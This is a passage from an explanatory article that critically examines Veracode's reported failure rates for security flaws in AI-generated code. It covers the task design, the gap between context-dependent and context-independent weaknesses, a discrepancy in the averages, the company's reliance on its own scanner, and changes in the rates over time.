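7. Which models did the researchers test, and when? It also matters whether they tested the models alone or as agents with tools.

### Veracode's 45%, 44% and 38%

Veracode, which sells security scanners, publishes one of the most widely reported figures on AI-written code, the share of tasks in which models introduce a known security flaw. That share was 45% in Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) and 44% in its July 2026 report, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026). The July result led to headlines such as Constantin's (2026) *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*, which refers to the pass rate. In October 2026, Veracode (2026) announced that the average pass rate had risen to 62%, which means a failure rate of 38%.

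The 2025 update describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four weaknesses. In each task, the model completes a single function, and at least one way of completing it introduces the weakness. Like the Copilot scenarios, these tasks are designed to give the model a chance to introduce a flaw, so the result doesn't measure the share of all AI-written code that is flawed.

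The prompt contains only the unfinished function and a comment describing the missing part. It doesn't mention security, which is reasonable, since programmers often forget to mention it. But it also omits the rest of the application, which affects two of the four weaknesses, cross-site scripting and log injection. Both occur when a program puts text from a user into a web page or a log without making it safe first. Veracode acknowledges that the models can't determine which variables contain such text. For the other two, SQL injection (inserting commands into a database query) and weak cryptography, the secure solution is right regardless of context.

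The results follow this division closely. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* gives pass rates of 83% for SQL injection and 87% for cryptography, where the tasks contained enough information, and 15% for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection, where they didn't. The low rates still have some meaning, because a careful programmer might make every doubtful value safe as a precaution. But a single average of 56% hides the gap between the two groups, which is the most important result in the data.

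The average is also hard to reproduce. The four rates come from equal numbers of tasks, so they should average to the overall rate, but they average to 49%. The difference can't come from Veracode skipping code that fails to compile, because nearly all the code compiled in 2026. The published averages may cover different sets of models.

The method doesn't check whether the code works. A function that never sends its database query can't be vulnerable to SQL injection, so it would pass. Veracode inspected a small sample by hand and found such cases extremely rare.

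A failure means that Veracode's own scanner reported the weakness. The company didn't review the results by hand because it chose weaknesses that it believes the scanner detects very accurately. It may be right, but it gives no error rates for this code, so readers can't correct the 45% for scanner errors. Veracode also sells the scanner and recommends scanning as a remedy.

The study doesn't compare AI models with human programmers, so it can't show whether AI-written code is less secure than other code. Programmers who saw only the same fragments might also fail many of the cross-site scripting tasks.

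The October 2026 results cover 18 models, led by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol with pass rates of 73% each. Earlier editions tested different sets of models, so part of any change in the average may come from which models were included. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) compares the July and October pass rates. Cryptography and SQL injection barely changed, and cross-site scripting rose from 15% to 18%, which would add less than one point to the overall rate. Most of the six-point overall gain must therefore come from log injection. In July, Veracode noted that it tests models on their own, without the tools or human review that programmers may use.

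Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) summarized its result at the time as "nearly half of all AI-generated code contains known security vulnerabilities" when the prompt gives no security guidance. The evidence behind the October figure supports a narrower claim. Veracode's scanner reported the targeted weakness in 38% of cases when 18 models, given no security instructions, completed short functions each designed to invite one of four weaknesses.
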